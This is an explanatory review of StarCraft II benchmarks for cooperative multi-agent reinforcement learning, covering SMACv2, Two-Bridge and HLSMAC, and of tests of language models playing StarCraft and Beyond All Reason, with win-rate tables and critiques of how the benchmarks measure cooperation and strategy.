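SMACv2 makes the battles unpredictable by changing the teams and starting positions every time. Each of its 15 scenarios uses one race and draws the units at random from three types. *MUTE* (2026) gives the odds for Terran teams as 45 per cent marines, 45 per cent marauders and 10 per cent medivacs, which are aircraft that heal other units. A team of ten can have 66 combinations of these types, and about 35 per cent of such teams have no medivac.

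In some battles, the two teams start in mirrored positions on opposite sides of the map. In others, the agents start in the middle, with enemies along the four diagonals. The unit an agent controls and the direction the enemy comes from are no longer fixed in advance.

Ellis and colleagues also replaced SMAC's fixed ranges with the game's own values for each unit, with a minimum attack range of two, so different unit types now have to use different tactics. Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. Ordinary QMIX and MAPPO agents did reasonably well in battles between equal numbers but won very few when outnumbered 23 to 20.

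Randomness forces agents to use their observations, but they may not need information from each other. Suppose every marine near a roach can see it. Some information is still hidden from each marine, but no teammate has useful information that it lacks. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's decision and that the other can't work out alone.

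An extra challenge puts six agents against five enemies and limits which agents can see each enemy. The first agent to see an enemy continues to see it as normal. Each of the others gets one random chance, with probability p, of being able to see that enemy. If that chance fails, the enemy stays invisible to the agent for the rest of the battle, even at close range. The recommended setting is p = 0, so only one agent sees each enemy. The challenge also removes the mask of available actions, because it would reveal which enemies were in range.

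When all the agents could see normally, QMIX and MAPPO won nearly every battle in some cases. With p = 0, they struggled to win even a modest share, and raising p to 0.5 hardly helped. The agents have no channel for sending messages, so one that sees an enemy can communicate only through its movements and attacks.

*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scenarios in which the makeup of the teams makes communication important. In one, ten banelings have to attack a single roach with help from an overseer, a flying scout. The overseer can find the roach but can't hurt it, so finding it is useful only if the banelings can respond.

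### How well do agents play SMACv2 now?

Researchers have not saturated SMACv2 as they did SMAC. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces MACA, one of the stronger recent methods. The table shows its win rates after 10 million training steps.

| SMACv2 scenario | IPPO | MAPPO | MACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 54% | 57% | 79% |
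| Terran, 5 against 5 | 58% | 51% | 74% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 38% | 42% | 63% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 38% | 53% | 76% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 22% | 40% | 63% |

MACA won 87 to 100 per cent of its battles on five original SMAC maps, so the new battles are clearly harder. Global information during training also seems more useful in the new battles. With ten units on each side, MAPPO beat IPPO by 5 to 18 percentage points. However, Ellis and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two methods, so the advantage may depend on the implementation.

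MACA improves on MAPPO mainly by assigning credit in three ways at once. It estimates the contribution of an agent's own action, of the whole team, and of the agent together with the teammates whose behaviour is most closely connected to its own. Its critic uses self-attention to identify those teammates. When the researchers kept this critic but assigned credit only to the whole team, the win rate with ten Protoss units was 56 per cent, close to MAPPO's 53, so attention alone accounted for little of the gain, as with DeepMind's relational agent.

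Results from 2026 are no closer to a 100 per cent win rate. *MAGIC* reports a win rate of 67 per cent in battles with five Protoss units on each side, compared with 48 for MAPPO and 37 for QMIX. In November 2026, *MASTARS* used QMIX to record SMACv2 battles for training other agents, and the recorded play was below near-expert level. Winning every battle may not be possible, since some random starts could be almost impossible to win from.

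Agents can also earn more reward without winning more battles. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a new method earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as many battles. The paper argues that reward is the better measure because the algorithm is trained to maximise it. This is fair when comparing algorithms, but the benchmark's stated aim is winning battles, and a team can do more damage without getting better at that.

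### Does SMACv2 test cooperation?

SMACv2 makes agents use their observations, but there is less evidence that it makes them use what their teammates know. In 2026, Tessera and colleagues studied both questions in SMAX, a faster version of SMAC. They compared agents with and without memory on nine SMAC-style maps and three SMACv2-style maps. Memory improved performance on all twelve, but it may help for different reasons. On a predictable map, an agent could use its memory just to keep track of time.

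They also measured whether one agent's history helped to predict a teammate's next action better than the teammate's own history alone. It did on six of the nine older maps and two of the three newer ones, the same proportion. They concluded that the redesign may not have increased the role of private information as intended.

This evidence is weak, partly because it covers only three of the newer maps. The larger problem is with the measurement. These agents act separately and can't send messages, so each agent's action depends only on its own history and chance. Once that history is known exactly, a teammate's history can't add any information about the action. An exact measurement should therefore give zero on every map, and the positive results probably come from errors in estimating the quantity from limited data. The comparison of agents with and without memory doesn't have this problem.

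Agents can also appear to cooperate when they have only memorised a shared habit. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, trained four agents in a game where each had to predict what the others would do. Agents with memory and observations scored 9.97, while agents that received no observations still scored about 9, because they had settled into predictable patterns during training. When the researchers replaced two agents with unfamiliar partners that followed fixed rules, every version scored below 5.

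When agents trained with such partners from the start, those with memory learned to observe them and predict their behaviour. The agents had already been capable of this, but the original game hadn't required it. SMAC and SMACv2 normally test agents with the same teammates they trained with, so a high win rate doesn't show that an agent could join a different team.

### What SMAC gave up

Samvelyan and colleagues state that SMAC is not meant for training agents to play the full game. Its agents never gather resources, construct buildings or choose which units to produce. They start each episode with a given army and fight one battle. SMAC therefore leaves out even the economic skills that CollectMineralsAndGas and BuildMarines test.

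SMAC also leaves out the camera and the cursor. In 27m_vs_30m, all 27 marines can receive a new order at the same step. A human player, or a mini-game agent, has to decide which marines most need attention. SMAC instead limits what each unit can see.

Finally, the opponent doesn't learn. SMACv2 varies the opponent's army from battle to battle, but the same script always controls it, so agents can exploit patterns in its play without the opponent adapting. AlphaStar, in contrast, trained in a league where opponents learned to counter its strategies.

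In return, the battles take little compute to run and are easy to score. A training run in the original experiments took 8 to 16 hours on one consumer graphics card, and every team faced the same kind of opponent. These are good conditions for comparing ways to train a team. Separate agents have no inherent advantage in skill at StarCraft itself, because a single controller with the same information could give all the same orders and could also combine what every unit sees.

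## What tests lie between the mini-games and the full game?

Two benchmarks published in 2026 use small StarCraft II scenarios in which fighting well isn't enough. In Two-Bridge, five marines can win either by reaching a beacon or by killing the enemy. HLSMAC has twelve maps, each designed so that a direct attack will probably fail and an old Chinese stratagem will work. Training on either takes far less compute than training on the full game, and standard methods do poorly on much of each. But the training runs were short, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the tasks.

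### The argument for a middle ground

Panda and colleagues argue that researchers have had to choose between tests that are too narrow and the full game, which takes too much training. Each mini-game tests one skill, and SMAC tests only combat, with armies that start so close together that the agents barely need to search for the enemy. Panda and colleagues cite an estimate that training an agent on the full game the way AlphaStar was trained takes more than a trillion steps of play. DeepMind's best mini-game agents trained for 10 billion steps.

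Simple agents have saturated only the easiest mini-game, although part of the argument for intermediate tests is that they have saturated the mini-games in general. The case for such tests doesn't depend on that claim. In a full match, a player decides all the time whether to fight. An agent could double the Grandmaster's score on DefeatRoaches without ever making that decision, because fighting is the only thing to do in that scenario.

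Other scenarios of intermediate difficulty came before Two-Bridge. In some custom scenarios from 2020, for example, agents had to gather resources and then fight with what they had built. Panda and colleagues object that researchers usually designed such scenarios for a single study, so different groups had no standard set on which to compare their methods.

### A cliff with two bridges

A cliff divides the Two-Bridge map into left and right halves, and units can cross only at two bridges. The learning side always has five marines, and the enemy has three, five or eight. Each force ratio comes in three layouts, which makes nine variants.

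| Layout | Learning side starts | Enemy starts | Beacon appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Left | Right | Right |
| Combat | Right | Right | Left |
| Navigate | Right | Left | Right |

Each half has three regions where a group of marines or the beacon can appear at random. The base layout allows 18 arrangements, with three possible regions for the learning side, three for the beacon and two remaining for the enemy. The exact positions within a region also vary. An agent therefore can't win reliably by memorising one route, which worked on many SMAC maps.

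The agents use raw commands, so they need no cursor or camera. They see a 32 by 32 minimap that marks walkable ground and the positions of both sides. They also see every unit's health, the elapsed time and the number of enemies left. There is no fog of war, and the enemy marines stand still until provoked. In these respects Two-Bridge is easier than FindAndDefeatZerglings, but it adds a long walk across the map and the choice of where to go.

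### Four possible endings

An episode lasts at most five minutes, or 600 decisions, and ends in one of four ways.

| Ending | What happened | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation win | A marine came within five game units of the beacon | +25 |
| Combat win | All the enemies died | +10 |
| Combat loss | All five marines died | −10 |
| Timeout | The agents achieved neither goal in time | −15 |

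The agents can send one marine to the beacon while the other four fight, but they can complete only one of the two goals because the first success ends the episode.

Panda and colleagues record how often each ending occurs because a win rate can hide important differences. Suppose two agents each win half their episodes. One either reaches the beacon or runs out of time, while the other either wins its battles or dies in them. The first needs to get better at finding its way, and the second at fighting.

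However, the way an episode ends doesn't always show what the agent was trying to do. In one pilot experiment, agents facing an equal force usually attacked, lost some marines and then retreated towards the upper right of the map. They reached the beacon only when it happened to lie on this route, but the episodes in which they reached it still counted as navigation wins.

### Mostly timeouts

Panda and colleagues trained agents with three methods for 10 million steps, using three random seeds. MaskPPO, a version of PPO that masks unavailable actions, controlled all five marines with one policy. MAPPO and QMIX treated each marine as a separate agent.

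In the base layouts, win rates stayed below about 60 per cent. Combat wins were rare, even when the agents outnumbered the enemy five to three. Most failures were not lost battles but timeouts, in which the agents completed neither goal, even though a timeout carries the largest penalty.

One likely reason is that the penalty comes so late. All three methods used a discount factor of 0.99, so at the start of an episode, a 15-point penalty 600 decisions away counts for only 15 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.04 points. Losing all five marines after 100 decisions brings a 10-point penalty, which counts for 3.7 points. An agent can therefore keep its discounted penalty lower by waiting than by risking a battle.

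The rewards for movement may also have held the agents back. At each step, the agents gain points for getting closer to the beacon on average and to the centre of the enemy group, and lose points for moving away from either. In the combat and navigate layouts, the beacon and the enemy are in opposite halves of the map. If the marines are between the two, moving towards one takes them away from the other, and the two rewards roughly cancel out.

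In another pilot, agents in the navigate layout went back and forth near a bridge and often committed to neither goal, as you would expect from rewards that cancel out. Panda and colleagues later judged these results unreliable because the list of available attacks revealed information about where the enemies were. In the final version, an agent can attack only enemies within range.

Even in the base layout, where both goals are on the same side, the distance rewards can mislead an agent because they measure distance in a straight line. Suppose a marine stands at the cliff with the beacon 10 units away on the other side, and the nearest bridge is 10 units up the map. Walking to the bridge raises the distance to the beacon from 10 to about 14, so the marine's side loses points for taking the right route.

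### Is there a real choice to make?

A test of choosing between goals should include situations that favor each one. In Two-Bridge, going for the beacon is a good plan in all nine variants. The beacon is unguarded, the enemies don't move unless provoked, and only one marine has to arrive, so an agent could in principle win almost every episode without firing a shot.

The final rewards also favour the beacon, with 25 points against 10 for a combat win. Panda and colleagues chose a larger reward for the beacon because the agents get less feedback on the way there, while combat also pays 0.05 points for each hit point of damage and one point for each kill. A marine has 45 hit points, so killing five of them without taking any damage earns

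5 × 45 × 0.05 + 5 + 10 = 26.25 points,

slightly more than the beacon. But five marines against five is roughly an even fight. An agent that loses it gives up 10 points for the defeat and another 11.25 for the health of its own marines. On average, then, the beacon should pay better against an equal or larger force.

Two-Bridge therefore shows which goal an agent comes to prefer under a given set of rewards, but not whether it can weigh one goal against another. Small changes to the map could test that. For example, if guards sometimes stood around the beacon, the agent would have to check for them before choosing a goal. A researcher could also find out how much of an agent's preference comes from the scoring by giving both wins the same final reward and removing the points for distance.

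### How much does 10 million steps prove?

Ten million steps amount to about 17,000 full-length episodes. DeepMind's best mini-game agents trained for a thousand times as many steps, and might have looked just as weak without that much training.

The settings also left little time for exploration. The share of random actions taken by QMIX's agents fell from 100 to 5 per cent over the first 50,000 steps. That is half a per cent of the training, or about 83 full-length episodes in which to find a bridge and a beacon by chance. MaskPPO had no entropy bonus to encourage exploration. On SMAC, better tuning turned several of QMIX's failures into near-certain wins, so tuning these methods might raise the scores considerably.

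Training on Two-Bridge also takes longer than its small size suggests. In two of the pilots, each run of 5 million steps took five or six days on one consumer-grade graphics card. The final version should train faster because it uses much smaller inputs. By comparison, the original SMAC runs took less than a day.

### One map, two forms of control

Two-Bridge supports both forms of control, so researchers can compare a single controller with a team of agents on the same task. They can't make this comparison between the mini-games and SMAC, which also differ in their maps, controls and rewards. No method won reliably in Two-Bridge's base layouts under either form of control, so dividing control among five agents can't be the only source of difficulty.

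However, the teams in this experiment faced only part of the difficulty of decentralised control. All five agents received the same observation of the whole map, and each also received a number identifying the marine it controlled. In SMAC, a marine may have to join a fight outside its sight range.

When the agents play, the two forms of control are very similar. MaskPPO's policy has a separate output for each marine and picks the five orders independently. A team trained with MAPPO also picks five orders independently, from the same information.

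The methods differed mainly in how they were trained. MAPPO and QMIX could use the exact coordinates of every unit and of the beacon to judge how well the team was doing, whereas MaskPPO had only the minimap and the list of health values. MaskPPO also lost a point for each marine that died, while the other two methods had no such penalty. The networks also differed in size. If one method won more often than another, any of these differences could be the reason.

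With all three methods, an agent also can't tell which dot on the minimap is its own marine once the marines spread out. The minimap doesn't identify individual marines, and the list of health values has no coordinates. The list of enemies within range gives the agent a hint. Moving as a group avoids the problem, but precise control of individual marines becomes very hard. Panda and colleagues left the coordinates out on purpose, so that agents would have to find their goals on the map.

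To measure how much decentralised control lowers performance, a researcher would have to keep everything else the same. One group of agents could observe the whole map and another only the area around each marine, with both groups using the same algorithm, rewards and network.

### Twelve stratagems

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns twelve of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a collection of ancient Chinese proverbs about cunning tactics, into StarCraft II maps for teams of agents. The maps are almost 80 by 80, compared with 32 by 32 in SMAC, and have cliffs and narrow passages taken from the game's official maps. Units can use special abilities such as burrowing or creating illusions. Buildings can be agents too, and on some maps the team can win by destroying a building or by surviving until time runs out.

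One map is based on "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao". In 354 BC, the state of Wei besieged the capital of Zhao. Zhao's rescuers marched on Wei's own capital instead of attacking the besiegers. This forced Wei's army to hurry home, and the rescuers ambushed it on the way.

On the map, eight hellions (Terran vehicles) and six marines are attacking the team's main building. The team's seven zealots are too far away to save it in time, and they would probably lose an open battle. But when the zealots approach the enemy's base, a script makes all the attackers turn back. The hellions are faster than the marines, so the enemy returns in separate groups that the zealots can defeat one at a time. The team wins by killing every enemy or destroying the enemy's main building, and loses if its own main building falls or all the zealots die.

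Hong and colleagues tested 21 multi-agent algorithms. The table gives the best average win rate on each map.

| Stratagem | What the team is meant to do | Best algorithm | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill with a Borrowed Sword | Take control of the strongest enemy unit | DOP | 99% |
| Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao | Threaten the enemy's base to end a siege | dTAPE | 97% |
| Create Something from Nothing | Scare the enemy away with illusions | dTAPE | 97% |
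| Clamour in the East, Attack in the West | Pretend to attack one base, then attack another | dTAPE | 94% |
| Secretly March to Chencang | Slip past the attackers and strike their base | RIIT | 88% |
| Shut the Door to Catch the Thief | Let the enemy in, then trap it | dTAPE | 82% |
| Lure Your Enemy onto the Roof, Then Take Away the Ladder | Fly to high ground and block the way up | dTAPE | 31% |
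| Lure the Tiger Down the Mountain | Draw the defenders away from their base | Qatten | 29% |
| Shed Your Skin Like the Golden Cicada | Escape underground | FOP | 3% |
| To Catch Something, First Let It Go | Sacrifice a few units to draw the enemy out | None | 0% |
| Exchange the Role of Guest for That of Host | Produce soldiers and fly them into the enemy's base | None | 0% |
| Replace the Beams with Rotten Timbers | Put up a building that releases fighters when destroyed | None | 0% |

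In nearly 80 per cent of the pairings of an algorithm with a map, the algorithm never won. QMIX won 88 per cent of its battles on the "borrowed sword" map and 85 per cent on the illusions map, but almost none on the other ten. Language models did worse than the best trained agents, winning 3 of 432 trials. All the maps can be won, since a human player won each one in an earlier version of the study by Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), also titled *HLSMAC*.

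The best algorithm, dTAPE, builds on a weighted version of QMIX that won only on the "borrowed sword" map when used by itself. dTAPE's listed settings turn on communication between agents, which may have given its team information that other teams lacked.

### How reliable are these scores?

Each training run used default settings and lasted only 2 million steps, a fifth as long as on Two-Bridge. Hong and colleagues trained all 21 algorithms once, then ran the nine best with three random seeds. The results changed a lot between the two rounds. On the "clamour in the east" map, QPLEX won 86 per cent of its battles in the first round but averaged 29 per cent over the three later runs. The standard deviation was 40, about what you would get if one run won 86 per cent and the other two won nothing.

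Qatten, by contrast, won no games on the "tiger" map in the first round but then averaged 29 per cent over three runs, probably because a single run succeeded. The other twelve algorithms had only one run each, so some of their zeros may be bad luck.

The maps also have fixed armies and scripted enemies, like those of the original SMAC, and Hong and colleagues don't describe any random variation in the starting positions. Agents might therefore win with a memorised sequence of orders. A good way to test this would be to train agents that can't observe the enemy, as Ellis and colleagues did on SMAC.

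### Measuring how a team won

Hong and colleagues also propose five measures to check whether winning teams used the stratagem: how often units come near the main target, how directly they move towards it, how often they use special abilities, how much damage they do to the target, and what share of the units survive.

The measure of direction is

(1/NM) Σ (v · t) / ‖t‖²

where v is the line from a unit's starting position to its final position, t is the line from its starting position to the target, and the sum covers all M units in N episodes. A unit that ends up at the target scores 1, and one that makes no progress scores 0. If the target is 50 units to the east and a zealot ends up 40 units east and 30 north, it scores 40 × 50 / 50² = 0.8.

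On the "Besiege Wei" map, dTAPE and the human player won in different ways. In the 2025 version, dTAPE's team destroyed the enemy's main building without losing any zealots. The human lost four of the seven zealots and did only 57 per cent of the damage needed to destroy the building, so must have won by killing all the enemy units. The human's game was closer to the ancient ambush than dTAPE's was.

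The measures are less useful when a plan depends on deception. In "Clamour in the East", two transport aircraft are supposed to fake an attack on the enemy's main base. The human player won despite scoring 0 for both nearness and direction. A decoy succeeds once the defenders react, and if it then flies back to its starting point, the formula records no progress.

People and learned agents differ more clearly in how they use abilities. In "Shut the Door", supply depots act as a gate that the team can lower into the ground. The human expert lowered it once and raised it once, while learning algorithms used the ability up to 600 times in an episode, mostly without any clear purpose.

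Hong and colleagues report that the measures explain win rates well, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of at least 0.6, in 40 per cent of the cases where they could compare the two. Some of these cases rest on very little data. Only three algorithms ever won on the "Besiege Wei" map, and with three data points, two unrelated quantities would reach an R² of 0.6 about 44 per cent of the time. The results for the illusions map, with up to ten algorithms, are more convincing.

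A team can also win without the intended trick. On the "Secretly March to Chencang" map, the zerglings are supposed to burrow or take another route around four hellbats (flame-throwing vehicles). RIIT won 88 per cent of its battles there, but in a replay it sent a few zerglings to distract most of the hellbats while the rest attacked the hellbats one by one. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the stratagem. Using decoys to split a stronger force is also a sensible strategy, though, and choosing it over the designers' solution isn't necessarily a sign of worse reasoning.

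### What nobody could solve

In "To Catch Something, First Let It Go", 24 zerglings face six marines and two siege tanks, which are artillery vehicles that fire best when dug in. The zergling team has to give up some units to have a chance of winning, because once the tanks have killed three zerglings, they pack up and advance with the marines, and the remaining zerglings can attack them in the open.

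None of the 21 algorithms learned to do this. In the 2025 results, each kept at least 95 per cent of its zerglings alive and did no measurable damage to the enemy, while the human player won with a third of the zerglings left. The agents probably learned to stay away because of the reward. Unlike SMAC's default, it subtracts points for the team's own losses, so carrying out the plan lowers the score at first. MicroStar learned to avoid the enemy on DefeatRoaches under a similar penalty.

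The "borrowed sword" map is easier because the trick takes a single action. The team has an infestor, a Zerg unit that can take control of an enemy unit, and nearly every algorithm learned to use this ability once per battle. The reward comes soon after, when the captured unit starts firing on its former allies.

On the other two maps that no algorithm won, the team has to produce units or put up a building before it can attack. The agents may have failed there for the same reason the first agents failed on BuildMarines, which is that several steps have to go right before any of them earns a reward. These maps come closest to the full game's mixture of building and fighting, but the team never has to gather resources or divide its spending between workers and soldiers, and Two-Bridge has no economy at all.

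## What do small StarCraft scenarios show about language models?

Language models can now beat StarCraft II's strongest non-cheating built-in opponent in full matches, but they still lose most of the small battles that researchers have tested them on. They often choose a sensible plan but fail to control individual units well enough to carry it out. Their scores also depend heavily on the software that connects them to the game, and many published scores are for models that newer ones have replaced. Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on the original seven mini-games.

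### A player that has never practised

A language model learns from large amounts of text, and a vision-language model also learns from images. Researchers usually test these models on StarCraft "zero-shot", meaning without training them on the task. The model receives a description of the situation, sometimes with a screenshot, and writes its next orders.

A reinforcement learning agent's score measures what it learned from the rewards in that scenario, while a language model's score measures how well it can apply what it has read. The same task can be hard for one and easy for the other. The first reinforcement learning agents on BuildMarines rarely completed steps that any strategy guide explains. But reading a guide gives a language model no practice at steering a wounded marine out of range.

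Language models are also slow. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AVA*, measured 2.3 seconds per decision for GPT-4o, compared with 0.01 seconds for a trained QMIX network. In most of these tests, the game therefore pauses while the model generates its answer.

### Turning text into clicks

In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) connected language models to PySC2, the interface that the mini-games use. They presented a revised version (2025) at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

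The model writes a command with its arguments, such as an order for one unit to attack another. The software finds the command in the model's answer and translates it into PySC2 functions, so the model doesn't have to control the cursor. For the attack order, the software draws a selection box around the first unit and then clicks on the second. A model playing Protoss has more than 100 such commands.

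The model gets a written report with the position and health of each unit on the screen, the commands it can use now, any errors from its last turn, and notes from a StarCraft wiki about the units nearby. It can also receive images of the screen and minimap.

Several language models can share control of one side. A "Commander" directs the army and a "Developer" handles production and technology. Below them, "CombatGroup" agents each control one kind of unit, and a "Builder" decides where each building goes. The agents coordinate by messaging each other in ordinary language, which SMAC's agents can't do. Control is less centralised than in the mini-games, but each agent still commands a group rather than a single unit.

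Li and colleagues tested these arrangements with GPT-4o-mini in full matches on the small Simple64 map. The table shows win rates over 12 matches at each of the seven difficulty levels where the built-in AI doesn't cheat.

| Who controls what | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with simple commands | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Separate agents control the combat groups | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
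| A separate agent places the buildings | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At level 3, wins fell from 11 out of 12 matches to none. The drop is much too large to be chance, but it could have come from adding agents or from requiring more detailed orders, since both changed at once. The combat agents often gave their units bad orders, and the Builder kept choosing dangerous or impossible sites, which are failures of detailed control. The messages also caused trouble, because they contained a lot of irrelevant or wrong information that the agents trusted unconditionally. A researcher could separate the two causes by having a single agent give all the detailed orders.

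Later systems have done much better with simple commands. *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) reports that a system which keeps a record of its strategy between decisions won 60 per cent of its matches at level 7, while the baseline won none.

### Eight scenarios for language models

LLM-PySC2 also includes eight new scenarios, four for a single agent and four for multiple agents. In one, a few Protoss units must sneak into the enemy's base and kill more than half of its workers. In another, stalkers must use Blink, a short-range teleport, to beat a group of roaches. Unlike SMAC's battles, these tasks require the model to understand written instructions, plan a route and use special abilities. Each scenario has three difficulty levels so that the tests will stay useful as models improve.

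The published results cover seven of the eight scenarios and vary widely between them. GPT-4o won all its episodes on one single-agent task, 80 per cent on another, 10 per cent on a third and none on the fourth. No model won any episodes on two of the seven scenarios. Bigger models weren't consistently better. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 won twice as often as the 70-billion version on one task and half as often on another.

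The same models also played some of SMAC's battles. In one, they control three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against three zealots, which fight up close. The stalkers should keep backing away as they shoot, but the models left them standing still under attack, and none of the six won a game. Li and colleagues advise against comparing these results with those of trained multi-agent systems, because the language models give orders at a different rate and control units in groups.

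### Trained agents against untrained models

Ma and colleagues designed the AVACraft benchmark to compare multi-agent reinforcement learning with vision-language models. It has 21 scenarios, including battles from SMAC and others with special abilities and difficult terrain. The opponent can be the built-in AI at level 7 or one of three scripts with different styles of play. According to the paper's summary, multi-agent reinforcement learning peaked at a win rate of 19.3 per cent after 5 million training steps, while vision-language models had win rates of 75 to 90 per cent without training.

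The trained agents played only 3m, a battle between two teams of three marines, so they can be compared with the vision-language models only on that scenario. MAPPO won 19.3 per cent of its battles there, QMIX won 27.1 per cent, and GPT-4o won 81 per cent. The vision-language models played twelve scenarios in the main comparison, and GPT-4o's average win rate across them was 31 per cent. The table shows some of these results, including those for Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that anyone can download.

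| Scenario | Battle | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 marines against 3 | 81% | 50% |
| mixed_units | 5 different Protoss units against 8 different Terran units | 79% | 60% |
| 8m2st_vs_35zg4b | 8 marines and 2 siege tanks against 35 zerglings and 4 banelings | 53% | 30% |
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 41% | 20% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 2 marines against 1 zealot | 23% | 15% |
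| 6r_vs_8z | 6 reapers against 8 zealots | 0% | 0% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper, each figure is based on 20 episodes, but 81 per cent of 20 isn't a whole number. The error margins fit about 100 episodes.

The comparison on 3m isn't a fair test of the two approaches. The trained agents had to learn to interpret images of 160 by 120 pixels. The vision-language models received much sharper screenshots and text giving the exact health and position of every unit. They could also look up facts about each unit in a database that drew partly on professional matches. Ma and colleagues also gave some trained agents the information in the text as a list of numbers, but it didn't help.

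AVACraft can also give trained agents unit data like SMAC's, but the comparison doesn't include an agent that receives it. Such an agent would probably do far better. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), QMIX won 98.8 per cent of its 3m battles in SMAClite, a lighter version of SMAC. The opponents and game engine differ, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but QMIX can clearly learn to win battles of three marines against three.

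The training was also short, and the agents earned a reward only for the final result, not for damage or kills. QMIX's share of random actions fell to 5 per cent within 50,000 steps, the first 1 per cent of its training. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might help, but 5 million steps already took 65 to 80 hours on two data-centre graphics processors because the image network was large.

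The researchers had built a good deal of StarCraft expertise into the software around the untrained models. This software assigned roles to the units, picked out the most important targets and retrieved facts from the database. On mixed_units, GPT-4-Turbo won 87 per cent of its battles with all three kinds of help and 20 per cent with none.

AVACraft shows that a vision-language model can win a small battle it has never practised, and that learning to fight such a battle from pixels and final results is slow. This isn't evidence that these models are better at micromanagement than trained agents.

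### Five mini-games in another game

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) returns to the 2017 mini-games' approach of using one small scenario for each skill. It uses Beyond All Reason, an open-source strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. Units choose targets and navigate around obstacles automatically, so the model can deal mainly with strategy.

The table shows win rates at the three difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest. The models played 30 games at each level, and the human baseline comes from 10 games. People used the same interface as the models.

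| Mini-game | Task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-Constrained Production | Meet economic and production targets in time | 93 / 67 / 20% | 100 / 83 / 23% | 73 / 20 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 60% |
| Multi-Front Defense | Protect several buildings from attacks on different sides | 93 / 60 / 37% | 80 / 13 / 0% | 37 / 23 / 17% | 100 / 100 / 60% |
| Fortified Base Assault | Scout a defended base and destroy its key structure | 90 / 47 / 20% | 100 / 57 / 30% | 90 / 37 / 33% | 100 / 100 / 70% |
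| Allied Team Skirmish | Win a two-against-two battle alongside an ally | 100 / 40 / 13% | 47 / 23 / 7% | 30 / 20 / 7% | 100 / 80 / 70% |
| Anticipatory Wave Defense | Prepare for waves of enemies announced in advance | 77 / 43 / 13% | 23 / 10 / 0% | 13 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 80 / 60% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest of the eight models in full matches, but Grok 4.6 did slightly better in the mini-games that test production and attacking a base. With 30 games per level, these small leads could be chance. Grok did far worse at defending several fronts and preparing for waves, by margins too large to be chance. A win rate in full matches would not show these differences between skills.

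Unlike SMAC, the team skirmish tests how well the model cooperates with an ally it has never trained with. But the ally is one of the game's scripted players. The team wins if its combined score for damage and surviving forces is higher than the enemy's, so a model that fights well enough on its own can make up for poor teamwork.

Kim and colleagues also tested the models in full matches, where built-in players filled all the other places.

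| Match | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100 / 43 / 30% | 73 / 0 / 0% | 57 / 7 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Two against two | 83 / 40 / 20% | 83 / 10 / 0% | 30 / 3 / 7% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Three against four | 17 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 80% |
| Four players, each alone | 20 / 7 / 0% | 7 / 0 / 0% | 13 / 7 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 70% |

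These results let us check whether performance in a mini-game predicts performance in the full game. Kim and colleagues point out that Gemini 3.7 Flash came first or joint first in both the team skirmish and the two-against-two matches. The link is weaker for the other models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the third-best win rate in the easiest skirmish, at 50 per cent, but won only 13 per cent of the easiest two-against-two matches. The rank correlation between these two win rates is about 0.5, which isn't much evidence of a link with only eight models.

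The win rates also depend on the software that turns a model's answers into orders. With the same Gemini model, the agent design from LLM-PySC2 won 13 per cent of the easiest multi-front defences, while Kim and colleagues' design won 93 per cent. Their design lets the model arrange units into groups and give each group a plan with several steps to follow until the next decision, which in some tasks comes a minute later. Without group control, the win rate in one-against-one matches at the middle level fell from 43 to 7 per cent.

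### What newer models can do

All the models in LLM-PySC2 and AVACraft are now several generations old. Even the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 models in RTSGameBench now have successors, GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Tests from September and October 2026 include some of the newer models, but mostly in full matches.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of these tests, also covers small battles. GPT-6 Astra writes a plan, and a fast model called JEV chooses the next action from a list, typically in under half a second. In full matches, the game keeps running while the models work. The pair won all four matches against non-cheating opponents, one each at levels 5 and 6 and two at level 7, at an average cost of $3.71. Four matches are too few to estimate a win rate, since a system that wins half its matches would win four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The pair lost its only match at level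 8, where the opponent cheats by seeing more of the map than it should.

The same two models then played on 35 maps from SMAC-Hard, a version of SMAC with more varied opponents. They won 7 of 105 battles, while JEV alone won 3. The plans raised the share of enemies killed from 17 to 38 per cent, but that was usually not enough to win.

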